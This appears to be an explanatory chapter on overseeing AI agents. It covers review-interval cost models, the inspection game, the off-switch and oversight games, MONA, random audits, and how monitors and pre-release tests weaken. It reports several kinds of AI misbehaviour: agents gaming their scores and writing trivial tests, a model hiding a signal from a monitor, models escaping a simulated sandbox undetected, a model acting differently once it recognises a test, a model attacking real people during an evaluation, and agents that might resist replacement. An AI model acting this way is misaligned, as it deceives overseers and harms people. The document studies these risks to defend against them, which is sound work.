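A score that was right when the evaluator chose it can become wrong for several reasons, and each reason needs a different kind of check.

| What changes | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's priorities | A new contract makes safety count for more | The weights, since the old measurements still hold |
| The circumstances | An update to a booking site makes the agent's tools fail | The agent's score profile, measured again |
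| What the agent gains by gaming | The agent finds the file that grades its work | Results that the score does not count |

Some changes in priorities and circumstances are predictable enough to write into a rule. For example, planners who have prepared a transport policy for every price of pollution credits only need to look up the current price. Paying people to continue overseeing an agent makes sense for changes that nobody could list in advance or that no instrument can detect automatically.

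Checking usually doesn't affect how fast priorities and circumstances change, so the evaluator only has to decide how often to check. But an agent that benefits from gaming its score may behave differently because of the checks.

### How often should reviews take place?

A simple model illustrates the trade-off when reviews don't affect how conditions change. Suppose that the best setting of the score drifts at a steady speed and that each review costs c and brings the score fully up to date. The error then grows in proportion to the time since the last review, and the loss grows with the square of the error. At time t after a review, the loss per period is (q/2)t², where q is larger if conditions drift faster or errors do more harm.

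With a review every T periods, the average cost per period is

c/T + qT²/6

The first term is the cost of reviews, and the second is the average loss between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval, T = ∛(3c/q). With c = 6 and q = 0.018, that is 10 periods.

| Periods between reviews | Cost of reviews | Loss from an outdated score | Total per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
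| 8 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

An interval 20% too long or too short raises the total cost by less than 5%, so rough estimates of c and q are good enough. Because of the cube root, the best interval also changes slowly, halving only when the cost of a review falls to one-eighth.

An agent with a short working life may not be worth reviewing at all. Over H periods without a review, the total loss is qH³/6. A single review helps most at the midpoint, where it reduces the loss to qH³/24. This saves qH³/8, which exceeds the review's cost c only if H is greater than the cube root of 8c/q. With the same numbers, a single review is not worth its cost on horizons under about 14 periods.

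The model assumes that the operator can recover from every loss. If one bad action could ruin the operator, the interval should depend on how much unsupervised time the operator can risk rather than on average cost. The model also assumes that conditions drift steadily. If they change randomly instead, the expected loss grows in proportion to time rather than time squared, and the formula for the best interval has a square root.

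### The inspection game

A regular timetable is a poor defence against gaming, because an agent that can predict the next check can behave well only for that check. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which an agent chooses whether to comply or cheat and an auditor chooses whether to check. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always checks, the agent complies. But checking a compliant agent wastes money, so the auditor stops, and the agent then has a reason to cheat.

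In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the game to two AI models, a solver and an auditor. The solver answers questions and receives r_A, or the lower amount r_M if the auditor catches a bad answer. A bad answer also brings the solver a gain Ω, because earlier training may have rewarded persuasive guesses. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a bad answer. It loses r_audit for every check, and a further r_fp if the answer was good.

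Behaviour is in balance when neither side can gain by changing. The solver is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain from a bad answer, and the auditor is indifferent when checking earns nothing on average. These two conditions give

share of answers checked = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose Ω is 1, the gap between r_A and r_M is 4, r_catch is 9, and the other two costs are 1 each. The auditor then checks 25% of answers, and 80% of answers are good. Doubling the gap to 8 to deter bad answers leaves the share of good ones at 80%, because the auditor then checks half as often. Halving the cost of a check raises the share of good answers to 85%.

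This result depends on the auditor being free to stop. If the developer commits to checking 26% of answers, however clean the record, honesty is the solver's better choice because the expected penalty of 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 is more than the gain of 1. The developer then has to keep paying for checks that find almost nothing, which is hard to justify. The necessary rate also rises with Ω, which the developer can't observe directly. If Ω doubles, the developer has to check more than half of all answers.

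### Rewards that adapt to keep the auditor working

Agarwal and colleagues instead have a controller program keep changing the rewards during training. They want to keep the models near the point where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to check. That point is not an equilibrium, but the models change gradually, so the controller may be able to hold them near it by adjusting the rewards in response.

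They tested this with two copies of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or accepts it. The developers' own values for the outcomes stay fixed: 1 for a correct program that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for a bug it catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug it misses. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measures the average of these values on separate problems and picks one of eight reward tables for the next round. It favours tables that have done well recently but sometimes tries others.

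| Training method | Share of all answers that were wrong programs, after training |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, the controller's default table | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The starting share was 61.9%. A model can lower it just by declining to answer more often, but the adaptive solver was also right more often when it did answer.

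The gains carried over only partly to 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The adaptive solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and by the developers' own values it did worse than the model before training. The controller had tuned the level of caution to one set of problems and received no feedback from the new ones. An adaptive scheme needs continued feedback to stay useful after such a change, and someone has to pay for that feedback. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the differences.

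### Agents that ask for oversight

Oversight would take less work if the agent referred doubtful cases to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to do so. The agent is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The agent's only aim is to maximise the person's utility.

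Suppose U is 4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the person knows U and blocks the action when U is −8, waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. The extra 2 is the value of the person's information, just as 0.21 was the value of learning the weight before choosing between A and C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never gains by disabling its off switch if the person is rational.

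But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, so it is better than acting only when e is below 40%. If the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, that limit falls to under 10%. An agent that is certain defers only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human is boundedly rational, an agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

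The agent's uncertainty is useful only because the agent's goal is to increase the person's utility. The recommender that could raise its score by preventing a review would be no more likely to accept one if it were uncertain about what its designers wanted.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the problem to many steps. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees. The human can correct an action only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing at that moment. Their main theorem says that if the agent gains by acting alone at some step instead of asking, the human does not lose. It needs two assumptions:

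- The game is a Markov potential game. When either player alone changes behaviour, that player's value changes by exactly as much as a single shared function, the potential.
- The part of the human's value outside the potential does not fall when the agent asks less.

If the agent gains by acting alone, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that amount plus the change in a second term, which by assumption does not fall, so the human also gains.

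The guarantee depends mostly on these assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that any gain for the agent is by definition a gain for the human. Overman and Bayati also allow each player's reward to differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, and then the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4. An agent that games its score has rewards that differ from the human's, so the guarantee is weakest for the agents an operator would most want it to cover.

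In their main experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to play the agent and the human in 144 simulated office and household tasks. In one task, a user asks for a first cryptocurrency trade without giving an amount. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. In this simulation, asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models can learn when to ask, but it does not show whether real people would give good answers.

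### Approval before the results are in

An overseer can also judge each step by whether it looks like a good idea, without waiting for the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick several steps ahead. MONA bases the reward for each action only on its immediate result and the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. Training then gives the agent no reason to set up a trick whose benefit the overseer doesn't foresee.

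In one test, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA did not learn to hide it, and its accuracy stayed at the level possible without nationality. In another test, a model with ordinary training learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but wrote better code, which the researchers confirmed with separate tests.

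MONA does not prevent one-step tricks, such as writing code that just prints the expected answers. It can also prevent an agent from learning good plans that no overseer would have foreseen. The approval must also not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden nationality signals came back.

That last result complicates the advice to revise a score after looking at results, because an evaluator who feeds those results directly into training may reward the trick that produced them.

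### Random audits and earned authority

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a scheme for personal agents that keep the same accounts and memory for months. An agent can at first only read files and mail. After enough verified work, it may draft messages, then send them, then run code, and finally spend money, with a person approving each payment. A verified incident moves it down a level. Audits are random because an agent that can predict them can game the rest of the scheme.

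Su argues that a long relationship can partly replace monitoring, because an agent with future budgets and permissions to lose has a reason to work honestly even when checks are rare. However, Su's formula understates how much the agent must value the future, because it assumes that slacking always ends the relationship and honest effort never does. Suppose a success earns a bonus of 1 if checked, the operator checks half of all results, effort costs the agent 0.25, and effort raises the success rate from 50% to 90%. The formula then gives a minimum discount factor of 0.2. Allowing for agents that slack but succeed, and agents that work honestly but fail, raises the minimum to about 0.57.

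The table gives results from Su's simulation of 3,000 tasks.

| Scheme | Verified success | False share of claimed successes | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54% | 33.3% | 7.1 |
| Bonuses, with checks on every task | 63% | 14.8% | 5.1 |
| Full scheme, with checks chosen task by task | 81% | 11.5% | 16.7 |

Checking every task more than halved the share of false claims but lowered the return, because the operator paid for every check and still used the same model for easy and hard tasks. The full scheme also sends harder tasks to stronger models, so its high return doesn't come from audits alone. The fall in false claims partly reflects the simulation's assumption that the agent cheats less when checks are stronger. Su acknowledges that giving an agent a valuable future can also give it a reason to resist being replaced.

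Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust caution after every action instead. Their program picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. U is the agent's own estimate of the action's usefulness. Δ measures how differently a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, rate the action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. This is a weighted sum, but its weight keeps changing:

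new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss from the last action, from 0 to 1, α is the target loss rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. λ therefore has no net change over 20 actions if one causes a full loss and the rest are harmless.

Adding up the updates over T actions shows why the target holds:

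average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT)

Once λ is high enough, the agent always takes the default. If the default is harmless, λ cannot rise much further, so the last term cannot stay above zero as T grows. In the paper's tests, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the target rate.

The bound covers how often losses occur, but the controller can count only the losses that are detected. If a monitor misses half of them, the true rate can settle at twice the target. The rule also does not protect against a single loss too large to recover from.

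### Overseers' mistakes and recognised tests

Monitors miss enough cases that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds, even after revising its monitor several times and checking it against known examples. Overseers can also be influenced. Farquhar and colleagues point out that under MONA, an agent still gains by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Monitoring costs money too, as the rise in OpenAI's computing costs showed.

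Monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), describes an AISI test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

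Tests before release have a different weakness: models increasingly recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's internal readings of its models during automated audits. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

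A test may remove few unsafe agents if most of them recognise it. Suppose one agent in five is unsafe and safe agents always pass. The test catches 90% of the unsafe agents that don't recognise it and none of those that do, because they behave well during the test. If no agent recognises the test, 2.4% of those that pass are unsafe. If 90% of the unsafe agents recognise it, 18.5% of those that pass are unsafe, only slightly below the 20% before testing.

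Bad behaviour is still informative when a model thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.

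For safety, where a good test result has lost much of its value, this favours observing an agent in use over relying on a fixed score from before release. An agent doing real work that cannot tell which tasks an auditor will check has to behave well on all of them to be sure of passing. A busy agent also soon completes the roughly 3,000 tasks needed to show that severe violations are rarer than one in 1,000. But an agent may behave differently if it knows it is being monitored, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

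Observing an agent in use also reveals a harm only once the agent has attempted it. If an agent issues refunds, the operator can start with a limit of $20 and raise it as random audits find no problems, so early mistakes lose little money. If an agent could do irreversible damage on its first day, the operator needs evidence before release, even from tests the agent may recognise as tests, and a way to block the worst actions before they take effect.
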